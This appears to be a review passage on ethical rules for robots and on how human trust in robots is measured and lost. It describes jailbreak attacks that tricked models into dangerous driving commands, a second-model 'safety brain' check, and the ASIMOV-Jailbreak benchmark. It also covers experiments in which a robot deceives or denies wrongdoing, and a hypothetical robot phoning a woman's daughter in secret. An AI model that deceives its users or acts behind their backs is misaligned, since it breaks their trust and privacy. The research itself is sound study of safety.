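A model may fail to follow its constitution if someone tricks it, so Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that checks the main model's commands before the robot acts. They did not build the full system, but they tested the central idea on seven driving situations from earlier research in which attackers had tricked a model into giving dangerous commands, such as driving into a pedestrian.

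A second model with no constitution and no special instructions judged five of the seven commands correctly. It got all seven right when it had to reason step by step and its prompt warned that the situation was real. With one generated constitution, it also got all seven right without either aid, but with Asimov's laws and an added fourth law, it got only five right even with both. Most of the benefit may therefore come from simply having a second check. Seven cases are very few, and Sermanet and colleagues assumed that nobody had tampered with the second model.

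They add that no constitution can protect a robot that receives false information about its surroundings. A request to deliver a cake looks harmless even if the box contains a bomb. A caller who convinced the robot that he was the woman's doctor might obtain her medication record without the robot knowingly breaking any rule.

### Training a model to keep its rules

Training can make a model better at applying rules than it would be if it only read them in its prompt. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, a revised benchmark that includes rules about what a particular robot can safely do. For example, a rule might forbid lifting anything over 20 kilograms. The model looks at a picture and points to the objects it may lift. It breaks the rule if it points to a forbidden one.

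The leading models of September 2025 broke the rules in between 38.6% and 75% of cases, and had particular trouble judging what a robot's gripper could hold. Jindal and colleagues then trained one of Google's robotics models on just 200 examples, which taught it to list every object in the picture, decide whether each one satisfied the rule, and only then point. A further round of training penalised it for pointing to anything forbidden. After this training, it broke the rules less often than any other model they tested, and its reasoning was half as long.

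This is encouraging, because the model learned a method that it could apply to new rules. However, the rules concerned the physical facts of weight, heat and grip, and a model that learned to check these has not necessarily learned to check whether a phone call would betray a confidence.

### Codes for AI models without bodies

AI companies also write codes of conduct for models that work mainly through text and software. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models mostly explains values and the reasons for them, and leaves the model to weigh them. It also includes a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec gives more weight to who issued an instruction. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product with the model, then the user's.

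This ranking would settle some disputes that Asimov's Second Law leaves open, though perhaps not in the way a user would like. If a home robot followed it, the manufacturer's instructions would generally take priority over instructions from the woman who lives with the robot. Anthropic's approach leaves more to the model's judgement. Sermanet and colleagues' results suggest that general principles work well only if that judgement is sound.

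### Safety tests of the Gemini robots

Google has extended the ASIMOV tests as its robots have become more capable. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemini Robotics 1.5, a system in which one model reasons about the physical world and makes a plan, and another turns the plan into movement. *Google Introduces Gemini Robotics 1.5 for Safer, Smarter Robots*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, repeated the company's claim that the planning model achieved the best results so far on the upgraded ASIMOV benchmark.

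Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a whole humanoid, followed in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe requests from the movement model, recognises impossible tasks, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. This benchmark is more relevant to a care robot than questions about chainsaws, because a robot that cannot tell whether a missed dose is dangerous should ask someone who knows.

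Parada calls the new planning model Google's safest so far at following safety constraints and detecting people nearby. It can stop the robot if someone comes too close, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that this kind of feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* (2026), a preprint that promotes its own scheme for governing robots, similarly says that a good score on ASIMOV-Agentic is evidence about a model under test conditions, but does not certify a complete robot or establish what that robot is allowed to do in a particular building.

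In November 2026, Google announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. According to NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe*, the company found that the model's ability to steer around hazards increased safe task completion by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. We can't tell from these gains how often the robot still failed.

Google also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of requests designed to trick a robot into doing something dangerous. Press accounts give different results. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which draws on a report in Ars Technica, gives a safety rate of 98.8% for a system using Google's Gemini 4 Argon model and 73.5% for the previous planning model. *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*, on the Belarusian site kv.by, gives 99.5% and 82%. Both report a large improvement, but Google designed the test and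 ran it on its own models.

Tests on physical robots have been less reassuring. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, a Romanian news report, describes earlier experiments by a group called Robocurve. In one, researchers put a baguette and a baby doll in front of a robot and told it to stab the object that was not the bread. Robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of the tests, and in 88% when the researchers deliberately blurred the camera images.

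### From test questions to conduct in a home

Most ASIMOV scores come from answers to questions, and a model that answers correctly may still behave badly when it controls a robot. A question draws the model's attention to the danger. If a prompt describes a robot secretly phoning a woman's daughter and asks whether this is undesirable, the model only has to say yes. A robot arranging that call in the woman's flat would have to realise, without being asked, that one of its rules applies.

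The robot also has to perceive what is happening. In Jindal and colleagues' tests, the leading models identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average, but all did worse with videos, and GPT-5's accuracy fell by 40%. The models were also less accurate at judging the effect of an action than the danger in a scene, and the best scored 74% on judging effects. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on the robot itself, generally did worse than large ones.

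Many wrongs also develop over time. One reminder to take a tablet is considerate, but twenty in an afternoon would be harassment, even if a model approved each one. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests of rule following and yes-or-no judgements cannot adequately show whether a model understands hazards and makes safe decisions. Their benchmark therefore includes 540 tasks that assess safety over longer sequences, as well as 1,092 based on a single moment. But it concerns physical safety, so a good score would not show that a robot is honest.

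Even a small error rate matters in a home, because the robot makes decisions all day. If it faced 50 decisions a day where an ethical rule applied and got 99% right, it would still make a mistake every other day on average. Many would be trivial, but a single phone call could reveal something the woman had kept from her family for years.

Finally, the benchmarks measure agreement with raters, who may not want what the woman wants. For ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal and colleagues asked five people about each written scenario and discarded scenarios that produced too much disagreement. This makes sense for a test that needs a correct answer, but it removes conflicts like the one between a mother who wants to be left alone and a daughter who wants to be told. To find out how a robot handles such conflicts, researchers would have to put it in people's homes and compare its logs with its rules and with what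 the residents had asked it to do.

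## How is trust in a robot measured?

Researchers measure trust in a robot by asking people questions, watching what they do, or recording signals from their bodies. The robot's logs can show whether it kept its rules, but not whether people trust it. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) found that studies of robots relied almost entirely on questions, which researchers usually asked once, after the interaction.

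### Questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published one of the best-known questionnaires in 2000, for automation in general. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is reliable". To get a single score, a researcher reverses the answers to the distrust statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averages all 12. The score therefore mixes opinions about a machine's honesty with opinions about whether it works.

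Kristin Schaefer designed the Trust Perception Scale-HRI for robots. People estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, "act consistently" or "malfunction". The full version has 40 items and a shorter one has 14. The researcher again reverses the negative items, then averages all the items to get a score between 0 and 100. The short version is mostly about whether the robot works, follows instructions and communicates, so a robot that did these things well but lied to its owner could still get a high score.

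The MDMT scores performance trust and moral trust separately. Ullman and Malle used it to test whether people distinguish the two. The measure's first version has 16 items in four groups.

| Kind of trust | Subscale | Sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | predictable, consistent, someone you can count on |
| Performance | Capable | capable, skilled |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, principled |
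| Moral | Sincere | sincere, genuine |

People rate how well each item describes the robot, from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very), or tick "does not fit" if they think the item makes no sense for a robot. The researcher averages the ratings in each subscale, leaving out any marked "does not fit", and combines the subscales into one score for performance trust and another for moral trust.

According to HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), Malle and Ullman started with 62 items and cut them to 32 and then 16. The database lists a report of the scale's reliability, which usually means that items in the same group get similar answers, but no test of its validity, such as whether the scores predict what people do. Malle and Ullman later revised the MDMT to have five subscales (reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent), which lets researchers distinguish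 openness from kindness. If a robot always tells a woman that it is about to phone her daughter, and then phones even when she objects, she might rate it as transparent but not benevolent.

### What a single average can hide

Suppose the woman tries two robots for a month each. Robot A never misses a reminder but phones her daughter in secret. Robot B is often late with its reminders but asks her before it calls anyone. She then rates each robot using the first version of the MDMT. The scores in this example are invented.

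| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Capable | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Ethical | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Sincere | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Performance trust | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| Moral trust | 1.75 | 4.25 |
| Average of all items | 4.0 | 4.0 |

She would probably let Robot A manage her tablets but tell it nothing, and confide in Robot B but keep her paper chart. A researcher who reported only the bottom row would conclude that she trusts the robots equally.

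The "does not fit" option can distort the average further. If the woman decides that no robot can be sincere and ticks "does not fit" for all four of those items, Robot A's average rises to 4.7, while Robot B's stays at 4.0. Robot A now seems more trusted, although her opinion of it has not improved.

A test of an ethical rule can miss the rule's effects if it measures trust with a single score. For example, a rule that makes a robot accept refusals might raise moral trust and lower performance trust by about the same amount, leaving the overall score nearly unchanged.

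### Watching what people do

Researchers can also count how often people accept what a robot offers, such as a suggested answer or a part it has assembled for a joint task. Agreement alone is weak evidence of trust, because the person might have chosen the same thing anyway. A better method is to have her answer first, show her the robot's answer, and let her change hers. If the robot's answer differs from hers on 10 questions and she switches to it on 6, she has followed its advice in 60% of those cases. If the robot was right on only 3 of the 10, she followed it too often.

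Other measures depend on timing. Hancock and colleagues cite research showing that the less people trust a robot, the sooner they step in while it is working. Sometimes they refuse to use it at all. The American military sent an armed robot called SWORD to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

What people are willing to risk depends on the situation. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) describes four situations that make people vulnerable: relying on a robot that may be incompetent, giving it personal information without knowing how it will use it, playing an economic game for money, and being close to a large, heavy robot. In a home, giving the robot personal information may reveal the most about moral trust. A researcher could compare how many skipped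 tablets the woman admits to the robot with how many are left in the box.

All these measures show reliance directly but trust only indirectly.

### Money sent in a trust game

In the trust game, which economists introduced in 1995, researchers treat the amount of money a player sends to an opponent as a measure of her trust. The player receives some money and can send any part of it. The experimenter multiplies what she sends, and the opponent decides how much to return. If she has $1,000, sends $500 and the experimenter triples it, the opponent gets $1,500. She ends up with $1,250 if the opponent returns half of that, but only $500 if it returns nothing. With tripling, she gains money only if the opponent returns more than a third of what it receives.

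Oksanen, Savela and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,077 Americans to imagine playing this game online with $1,000. Each participant had one of six opponents, called either Michael or jdrx894, and described as a robot, as an artificial intelligence, or not at all. These are the average amounts they chose to send:

| Description of opponent | Michael | jdrx894 |
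|---|---|---|
| A robot | $460 | $540 |
| An artificial intelligence | $455 | $493 |
| Name only | $416 | $489 |

Oksanen and colleagues had predicted that people would send less to robots and AI, but the differences between the three descriptions were not statistically significant. The opponent's name did affect how much people sent, though not as they had expected. Opponents called jdrx894 received $507 on average and those called Michael $444, although the name explained only about 1% of the variation. Oksanen and colleagues suggest that people may regard machines as rational players without hidden motives. They also mention that people in economic games tend to trust men less than women, which could explain why Michael received less.

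Among the 720 people whose opponent was a robot or an AI, confidence in one's own ability to use robots was the best predictor of sending more money. People with a degree in technology or engineering also sent more, as did people who scored high on openness to experience, while conscientious people sent less. But all the characteristics examined explained only 9% of the variation in how much people sent.

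The game has an advantage over most measures of trust in robots because the opponent's skill is irrelevant. The opponent only has to decide whether to share, so the amount sent should reflect something close to moral trust. But it may also reflect generosity or a liking for gambling, and some participants may have wondered why a robot would want $1,500.

This version was also a weak test of behaviour. The money was imaginary, the opponent never made a move, and half the participants finished the game in 44 seconds or less. Oksanen and colleagues did not check whether people had noticed the word "robot" or understood how to make money. They also cannot be sure that participants assumed that opponents without a description were human. They still conclude that companies should not hide that an online agent is a machine. Their results do at least suggest that requiring robots to identify themselves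 need not reduce people's trust in them when they first meet.

### Brain activity and hormones

Sensors can record a person's reactions without interrupting the interaction. Scalp electrodes detect changes in the brain's electrical activity within milliseconds, and skin sensors detect the sweating that comes with arousal. These measures can show when someone reacted and whether, for example, they responded differently to a lie than to a mistake. They may also detect reactions that people do not notice or would rather not admit.

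Pulse and brain signals cannot show by themselves that a person's trust in a robot has changed. If a woman's pulse quickens when a robot speaks, she may distrust it, but she may also have been startled or have just stood up. Some heart medicines slow the pulse regardless of what the patient feels. Brain signals are ambiguous too, because surprise, effort and attention can produce similar patterns.

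Hormones change more slowly. Hancock and colleagues noted that studies of trust between people often use measures related to the hormone oxytocin, and proposed trying these with robots. But a blood or saliva sample reflects everything that happened in the preceding minutes, so researchers cannot use it to identify the remark that caused a change. To interpret any of these signals as trust, researchers have to compare them with people's answers or behaviour, and any flaws in those measures also affect the interpretation. An experiment on robots' moral conduct, with the humanoid robot Pepper, has nonetheless used brain recordings.

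### Calculating calibration

None of these measures shows whether a robot deserves the trust it gets. For that, researchers need to compare what people expect of the robot with what it does. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, calls the gap between trust and capability "calibration error". It is easy to calculate if both are success rates:

calibration error = expected success rate − actual success rate

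Suppose the woman expects the robot to notice 95% of missed tablets, and tests show that it notices 80%. Her error is +15 percentage points, so she overtrusts it. Her daughter expects 60%, an error of −20 points, so she undertrusts it. Their average error is only −2.5 points, which makes the family look almost perfectly calibrated although both estimates are far off. A researcher should therefore also report the average size of the errors, ignoring direction, which is 17.5 points here.

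The calculation works only if people give their expectations in the same units as the robot's record. Schaefer's percentages come close, but a rating of 6 out of 7 for "reliable" does not mean that someone expects the robot to succeed 86% of the time. The record also has to be long enough, because a robot that has noticed 8 of 10 missed tablets could plausibly have a true success rate from about 50% to well over 90%.

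Researchers can calculate calibration for moral trust too, if the expected conduct is specific. If the woman believes the robot always warns her before it phones her daughter, and its log shows a warning before 18 of 20 calls, her error is +10 percentage points. Researchers couldn't get a success rate for "principled" or "sincere" from a log, so they would have to break such words down into acts they can count.

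Trust scores can be high even when a robot performs poorly. In Kalluri's computer simulation of human-robot teams, the least successful scenario produced the most trust. The simulated people's trust averaged 73.2, while only 33.4% of tasks succeeded. No real people took part, so the result shows only what can happen under Kalluri's assumptions.

### What drives trust?

Hancock and colleagues combined the results of earlier experiments and surveys to find out what makes people trust robots. They started with 29 studies and used 10 papers that reported correlations and 11 that compared groups. A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The difference between groups, *d*, is measured in standard deviations, and 0.8 or more counts as large. Numbers in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

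| Factor | Correlation with trust (*r*) | Difference between groups (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot, overall | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.31) | 0.67 (0.48 to 0.85) |
| Its performance | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 0.71 (two studies only) |
| Its other attributes | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| The person | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) | −0.02 (two studies only) |
| The team, task and setting | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.47 (0.23 to 0.71) |

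Performance, which includes reliability and false alarms, had the strongest effect on trust. A *d* of 0.71 means if researchers picked one person at random from each group, the one who had met the better-performing robot would report more trust about 69% of the time. But a correlation of 0.34 means performance accounted for only about 12% of the differences in trust.

Hancock and others updated the analysis in 2021 in *Evolving Trust in Robots*. They kept the same three broad categories and identified further factors within each that affect trust. *Between Fear and Trust* (2022) reports that the robot's performance and attributes again influenced trust more than the person's characteristics did, but that people's expectations of the robot's performance and their satisfaction with the interaction also predicted trust.

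Kalluri reports that, in the update, trust had a correlation of 0.60 with the robot's performance and 0.45 with its attributes. The correlations were 0.27 for the person's abilities, 0.22 for the person's characteristics, 0.27 for the team and 0.17 for the task. If these figures are right, performance accounts for about 36% of the differences in trust, three times as much as in 2011. But they need checking against the original, because Kalluri gives the number of studies in the update as 69 in one place and 142 in another.

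McKenna and colleagues reviewed studies published between 2011 and mid-2020 and reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Experiments were most likely to increase trust when people had to rely on a robot of uncertain competence, one of the four kinds of vulnerability the researchers distinguished. The researchers recommend improving robots' performance in those situations.

These analyses do not show that people care little about a robot's moral conduct, because a meta-analysis can only combine what researchers have already studied. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues used 21 additional search terms, including "false alarm", "workload" and "anthropomorphism", but none for honesty, fairness or privacy. Their examples of robot attributes are personality, closeness to people and resemblance to a human, and breaking a confidence would not fit well under any of these.

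Experiments that vary a robot's intentions suggest that intentions affect trust. Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021), in *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, showed people short videos of a Pepper robot playing a shell game. In one study, with 155 participants, the robot guessed correctly either three times out of four or once out of four. In another, with 157, its intentions either matched those of the human player or conflicted with them. People trusted the robot more when it was competent, and also when it was on the player's side. Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, also analysed social trust separately from trust in a robot's competence, using 20 studies of children. However, a robot can be on someone's side without following ethical rules, for example by cheating for its owner.

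### Scales that do not match

A meta-analysis treats different trust scores as if they measure the same thing, which they may not. Of the 34 articles that de Souza and colleagues reviewed, nine measured trust with questions the researchers had made up, such as "How trustworthy did the robot appear to you?", and only seven relied on a validated scale. Another eight combined several measures.

A study can also define trust in one way and measure it in another. In *Trust*, a survey of recent experiments, Law and Scheutz (2019) sorted trust into performance-based and relationship-based kinds and checked whether each paper's definition, research question and measure belonged to the same kind. If a researcher defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to a robot's intentions but asks only whether the robot is dependable, the answers will not measure trust as the researcher defined it.

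Researchers do not agree whether robots need scales of their own. In *Old Wine in New Bottles*, Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert see no compelling reason so far to prefer one measure of trustworthiness over another for a particular kind of agent. Using the same scale for a nurse and a robot would let researchers compare them directly, provided people understand the words in the same way for both.

### Questions that make no sense for a machine

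Many people doubt that words such as "sincere" apply to robots. In *Can you trust your trust measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) gave some participants common trust questionnaires with two extra options, "not applicable to this robot" and "not applicable to robots in general". People used both options, especially for questions about the social side of trust. Their judgments of what applies to robots in general also changed with the context, which suggests that they had no settled idea of what a robot is.

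Average trust scores did not differ significantly between participants who had these options and those who did not. This is reassuring for researchers who only need the average, but it also means the average cannot show whether participants found the questions meaningful. Someone who has to rate a robot's benevolence will pick a number even if she finds the question absurd, and researchers cannot distinguish her rating from a considered one.

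Letting people tick "does not fit" creates a different problem, because an ethical rule may change who gives a rating. Suppose 100 people meet a robot. Sixty give it an average of 5 for moral trust, and 40 tick "does not fit". The robot then explains its ethical rules. The 60 keep their ratings, while the other 40 decide that the questions make sense and give it a 3. The average falls from 5 to 4.2, although nobody thinks worse of the robot. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for a loss of trust by reporting how many people ticked "does not fit" and by comparing the same people's ratings before and after.

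### Videos, single ratings and real conduct

Much of the evidence comes from people who have never been in a room with the robot. Participants in Christoforakos and colleagues' experiments watched a video of about a minute, in which the human player was blurred and the player's hand movements were sped up by 50%. Video lets researchers show everyone the same behaviour, but viewers have nothing to lose if the robot guesses wrong. Hancock and colleagues note that a robot's size, closeness and behaviour affect trust, and a viewer at home cannot feel how large or close the robot is.

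A single rating also doesn't show how trust changes over time. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, a review of work on robots for older adults, stresses that trust keeps changing and depends on context. The woman might rate her robot highly on a questionnaire at the end of the first week because it is polite, then lose trust in the third week when her daughter mentions a phone call she knew nothing about.

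People do not always act on the trust they report. Christoforakos and colleagues cite an experiment by Robinette and others in which a robot's poor performance lowered people's reported trust, and these ratings were related to whether people chose to use the robot as a guide. But in an emergency-evacuation study, people followed a robot that had already made mistakes. Christoforakos and colleagues also cite Kulms and Kopp, who found that a human-like design raised the trust people reported in computer advisers, while competence may be essential for the trust people show in their behaviour.

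Hancock and colleagues recommend combining questionnaires with objective measures. Suppose a woman gives her robot 6 out of 7 for sincerity but still hides her pills from it. She may have been polite on the questionnaire, or she may trust the robot but fear what her daughter would do with the information. A researcher with only one of these measures would not know to ask her which explanation is right.

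## What happens to trust when a robot breaks a moral rule?

People trust a robot less after it breaks a moral rule, and some experiments suggest that they lose more trust than after an equally harmful mistake. Suppose a woman's robot fails to remind her to take a tablet because its clock is slow, and a week later it secretly phones her daughter. The missed reminder violates performance trust and the phone call violates moral trust, but the two also do different amounts of harm. If she minds the phone call more, it could be because the call was dishonest or because it led to a worse family row. To compare the two kinds of violation fairly, researchers need a robot that causes the same harm in both cases.

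### A search game with equal losses

Rezaei Khavas and colleagues designed an online game to do this and described their plan in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*. A person and a robot team up to search an area for hidden targets. Each target affects a team score and may also affect the individual score of whoever picks it up.

| Target | Team score | Individual score |
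|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 |
| Red circle | −100 | 0 |
| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 |

The game encourages players to pick up only gold stars. A robot that collects red circles seems incompetent because nobody gains from them, while a robot that collects pink triangles seems selfish. If the robot picks up two gold stars and five red circles in one round, the team loses 300 points. With five pink triangles instead of the circles, the team still loses 300, but the robot gains 500 for itself. Each participant plays with only one kind of robot, and both kinds bring the team the same score in corresponding rounds.

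The player cannot see what the robot does during a round. At the end, she decides whether to add its score to the team's total or discard it, and only then finds out what it collected. If she thinks the robot did more harm than good, she should discard its score. Strictly speaking, this choice measures reliance, but she makes it soon after learning what the robot did in the previous round.

In *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette, 2022), about 100 people played ten rounds online for $4 each and filled in the MDMT questionnaire. The paper's preliminary results showed that the moral violation significantly affected trust. In the full results, published in 2024, Rezaei Khavas and colleagues reported that the moral violation reduced trust more than the performance violation did.

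The loss to the team cannot explain this difference, because it was the same for both robots. Players may have resented the selfish robot. They may also have reasonably predicted that the clumsy robot might do better in the next round, while the selfish robot had a reason to carry on because it profited from the team's losses. That prediction requires no moral feelings, and the game does not separate the two explanations.

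The game is also rather artificial, since a robot has no obvious use for points and players had to remember what each shape meant. Trivedi and colleagues therefore planned a version set in a realistic 3D office, where a fire extinguisher would help the team, a fire would harm it, and a "life potion" would benefit only its finder.

### Why one betrayal may outweigh one mistake

Psychologists have found that people give more weight to successes when judging someone's competence, but more weight to failures when judging integrity. A pianist who plays a difficult sonata well is still a good pianist if she makes a mistake in a scale the next morning, but a cashier who steals from the till once is a thief, however many days he has left the money alone. This makes some sense, because an unskilled person could not have played the sonata, while a dishonest person can behave honestly whenever it suits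 him.

If people judge robots in the same way, a robot could lose their trust over one secret phone call, even after months of discretion, but would not lose it over one late reminder after months of punctual ones.

A small laboratory experiment in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (Jelínek and Fischer, 2023) fits this pattern. Participants played a guessing game with a humanoid robot about 32 centimetres tall, controlled by a hidden operator. The robot mimed or described words, and participants could win a chocolate by guessing correctly or lose it by guessing wrong. The robot behaved well for the first three sections of the game, but in the fourth it became mean and played against its teammate.

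Moral trust on the MDMT fell significantly between the first and fourth sections (p = 0.003). The change in performance trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but technical problems had forced Jelínek and Fischer to discard 10 of their 24 participants, and with only 14 left, they could easily have missed a real fall. Everyone also went through the sections in the same order, so other factors, such as boredom, could also explain the change.

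### Does it matter that the offender is a robot?

In a larger experiment, 402 American adults watched videos of an agent called Ray, who was either a humanoid robot or a young woman. A narrator put seven dilemmas to Ray. Six involved moral norms about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty, and the seventh had no moral content. Ray's answers either upheld all the norms or violated all of them. Participants rated how good each answer was and how responsible Ray was for it, then completed the MDMT.

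Participants judged bad answers to be about equally bad whether Ray was a robot or a woman. In both cases, the worse they thought the answers were, the less they trusted Ray. The robot's ratings for reliability and capability fell along with those for ethics and sincerity, so a moral failing may also make a robot seem worse at its job.

In a laboratory, another 92 people then read the same dilemmas aloud to either the robot or the woman. Trust again depended on how good the answers seemed. Trust in the woman also depended on how responsible people thought she was, whereas people trusted the robot most when they thought it had behaved well but was not very responsible for doing so.

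One dilemma in the laboratory produced a larger gap between the robot and the woman. On a scale from 1 to 7, the robot's fair answer scored 6.3 for goodness and its unfair answer 2.1, while the woman's scored 4.9 and 4.4. The dilemma touched on people losing their jobs, which may be a sensitive subject when the speaker is a machine.

These results have several weaknesses. Ray only said what it would do, and nobody suffered as a result. The same people rated both Ray's answers and their trust in Ray, so some may have judged the answers harshly because they already distrusted Ray. The laboratory version also did not randomly assign participants to the robot or the woman. The robot was too big to keep moving, so earlier participants met it and later ones met the woman.

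### Interruptions and bad advice

Robots can also lose trust by breaking milder rules, such as the social norm against interrupting. In a study published in *Science Robotics* in 2026, the humanoid robot Pepper broke norms of this kind. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that 50 healthy men each talked face to face with Pepper for about two and a half hours, while a hidden operator controlled it from a script. Pepper was expressive with one group and stayed motionless with the other.

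The researchers write in Fortune (2026) that the expressive robot gestured, nodded and made eye contact. Both versions of the robot sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted people or pushed illogical suggestions. The researchers recorded participants' trust ratings, their brain activity, the robot's influence on their decisions, and their saliva levels of oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding.

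The errors reduced trust in both versions of Pepper. The researchers write in DT Next that when the expressive robot made an error, activity increased in two regions at the front of the brain. One responds to broken expectations, and the other helps people infer what someone else intends. Oxytocin also rose, and higher levels were associated with lower trust and fewer accepted suggestions. The motionless robot's errors did not produce this coordinated response. According to George Mason University, the researchers suggest that people took the expressive robot's failures as offences by a social partner rather than technical glitches.

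If that is right, the same interruption can seem ruder when the robot appears to have a mind. But the evidence is indirect. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports that the brain activity findings came from exploratory analyses, which are more likely than planned tests to turn up chance patterns. Activity in a region that helps people infer intentions also does not show whether they inferred any, or which ones.

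Pepper's errors included both bad manners, such as interrupting someone, and signs of incompetence, such as making an illogical suggestion, so the study cannot show how much trust the robot lost by breaking a norm. All the participants were young men, and they met only one model of robot. The researchers want to repeat the work with women, other age groups and other cultures, and to test whether an apology would help.

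### Apology or denial?

Other researchers have tested apologies and denials, starting with people. In a 2004 experiment, Kim and colleagues showed participants a job interview with an accountant who faced an accusation about a client's taxes. When she was accused of not knowing the tax code, participants trusted her more if she apologised than if she denied it. When she was accused of filing the taxes wrongly on purpose, they trusted her more if she denied it. An apology admits guilt, which damages a reputation for skill less than a reputation for honesty.

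Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) tested whether the same holds for a robot in *I Don’t Believe You*. Their 82 participants, aged 18 to 32, played a ten-round shooting game on tablets against a NAO robot called Echo. Before the third round, Echo promised not to "immobilize" the player, which meant freezing the player's spaceship. It broke the promise during that round by freezing the ship for 15 seconds.

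Echo then presented the act either as a mistake ("Oh no! I hit the wrong button!") or as deliberate ("Yes! You're immobilized!"). After the round, it either apologised or denied pressing the button. In the next round, the participant received a power-up that could either blast asteroids or freeze Echo. Players earned about 90 points on average for blasting asteroids and only about 58 for freezing Echo, so taking revenge usually meant scoring fewer points.

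The table shows how many people froze Echo at this first opportunity and their ratings after the game, on scales from 1 to 7. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the other averages that Sebo and colleagues published.

| How Echo presented the act | What it did afterwards | Players who froze Echo | Trust in Echo | "Echo lied to me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Apologised | 3 of 21 | 3.54 | 5.05 |
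| Mistake | Denied it | 6 of 21 | 2.73 | about 5.7 |
| Deliberate | Apologised | 6 of 20 | 2.88 | 6.50 |
| Deliberate | Denied it | 12 of 20 | about 3.2 | 5.05 |

Every participant had suffered the same broken promise and 15-second loss, yet the proportion who froze Echo ranged from 14% to 60%, depending on its apparent motive and how it responded to being caught. Many of those who froze Echo at the first opportunity said afterwards that they had wanted to retaliate. People whose robot had seemed to break its promise deliberately were significantly more likely to freeze it at the first opportunity, but not at the second or third.

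The trust ratings are harder to interpret. As with the accountant, an apology worked better than a denial when Echo had apparently made a mistake. When Echo had acted deliberately, people reported slightly more trust after a denial than after an apology, but the difference could easily be due to chance. So the group most likely to take revenge did not report the least trust. Sebo and colleagues suggest that freezing Echo was an immediate reaction, while the questionnaire gave people time to reflect.

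The last column shows that participants agreed more strongly that Echo had lied when it gloated and then apologised than when it gloated and then denied everything, even though the denial was a further lie. The apology confirmed that Echo had broken its promise, while the denial may have left some people wondering whether the game had malfunctioned.

A denial of this kind protects trust by hiding the evidence against the robot. The robot is then less trustworthy than before, because it has also lied, and anyone who believes the denial will overtrust the robot. Sebo and colleagues therefore advise caution, pointing out that in Kim and colleagues' research, people whose denial turned out to be false were trusted less than if they had apologised. A home robot would be at high risk of being found out, since its log might record the call it denied making.

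The experiment had no group in which Echo kept its promise, and none in which it broke the promise and stayed silent. It also measured trust only once, after the game. It can therefore show which responses did better than others, but not how much trust Echo lost or recovered.

Twenty participants felt that they had promised not to freeze Echo in return. Unexpectedly, although Echo had broken its own promise, 90% of them never froze it, compared with 52% of the others, and they also trusted it more. Sebo and colleagues think these participants may simply have been trusting people.

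### Harm by error or by choice

In experiments, robots often break moral rules by being greedy, selfish or treacherous. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) object in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* that real robots do not have these motives. They think that when a robot harms someone, the reason is more likely to be that its designers put one goal ahead of another, such as a team's mission ahead of one member's safety.

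In one study, 44 students carried out two simulated military missions on a computer. A virtual partner, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, led the way and warned of explosives. In each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead of the student, who was startled but not harmed in the game. In one mission, the partner later explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route to save time, knowing this was dangerous.

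Students rated their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity on a scale from 1 to 5, once before the explosion, once after it, and once after the explanation. These are the averages for human and robot partners together:

| Trait | Explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
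| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
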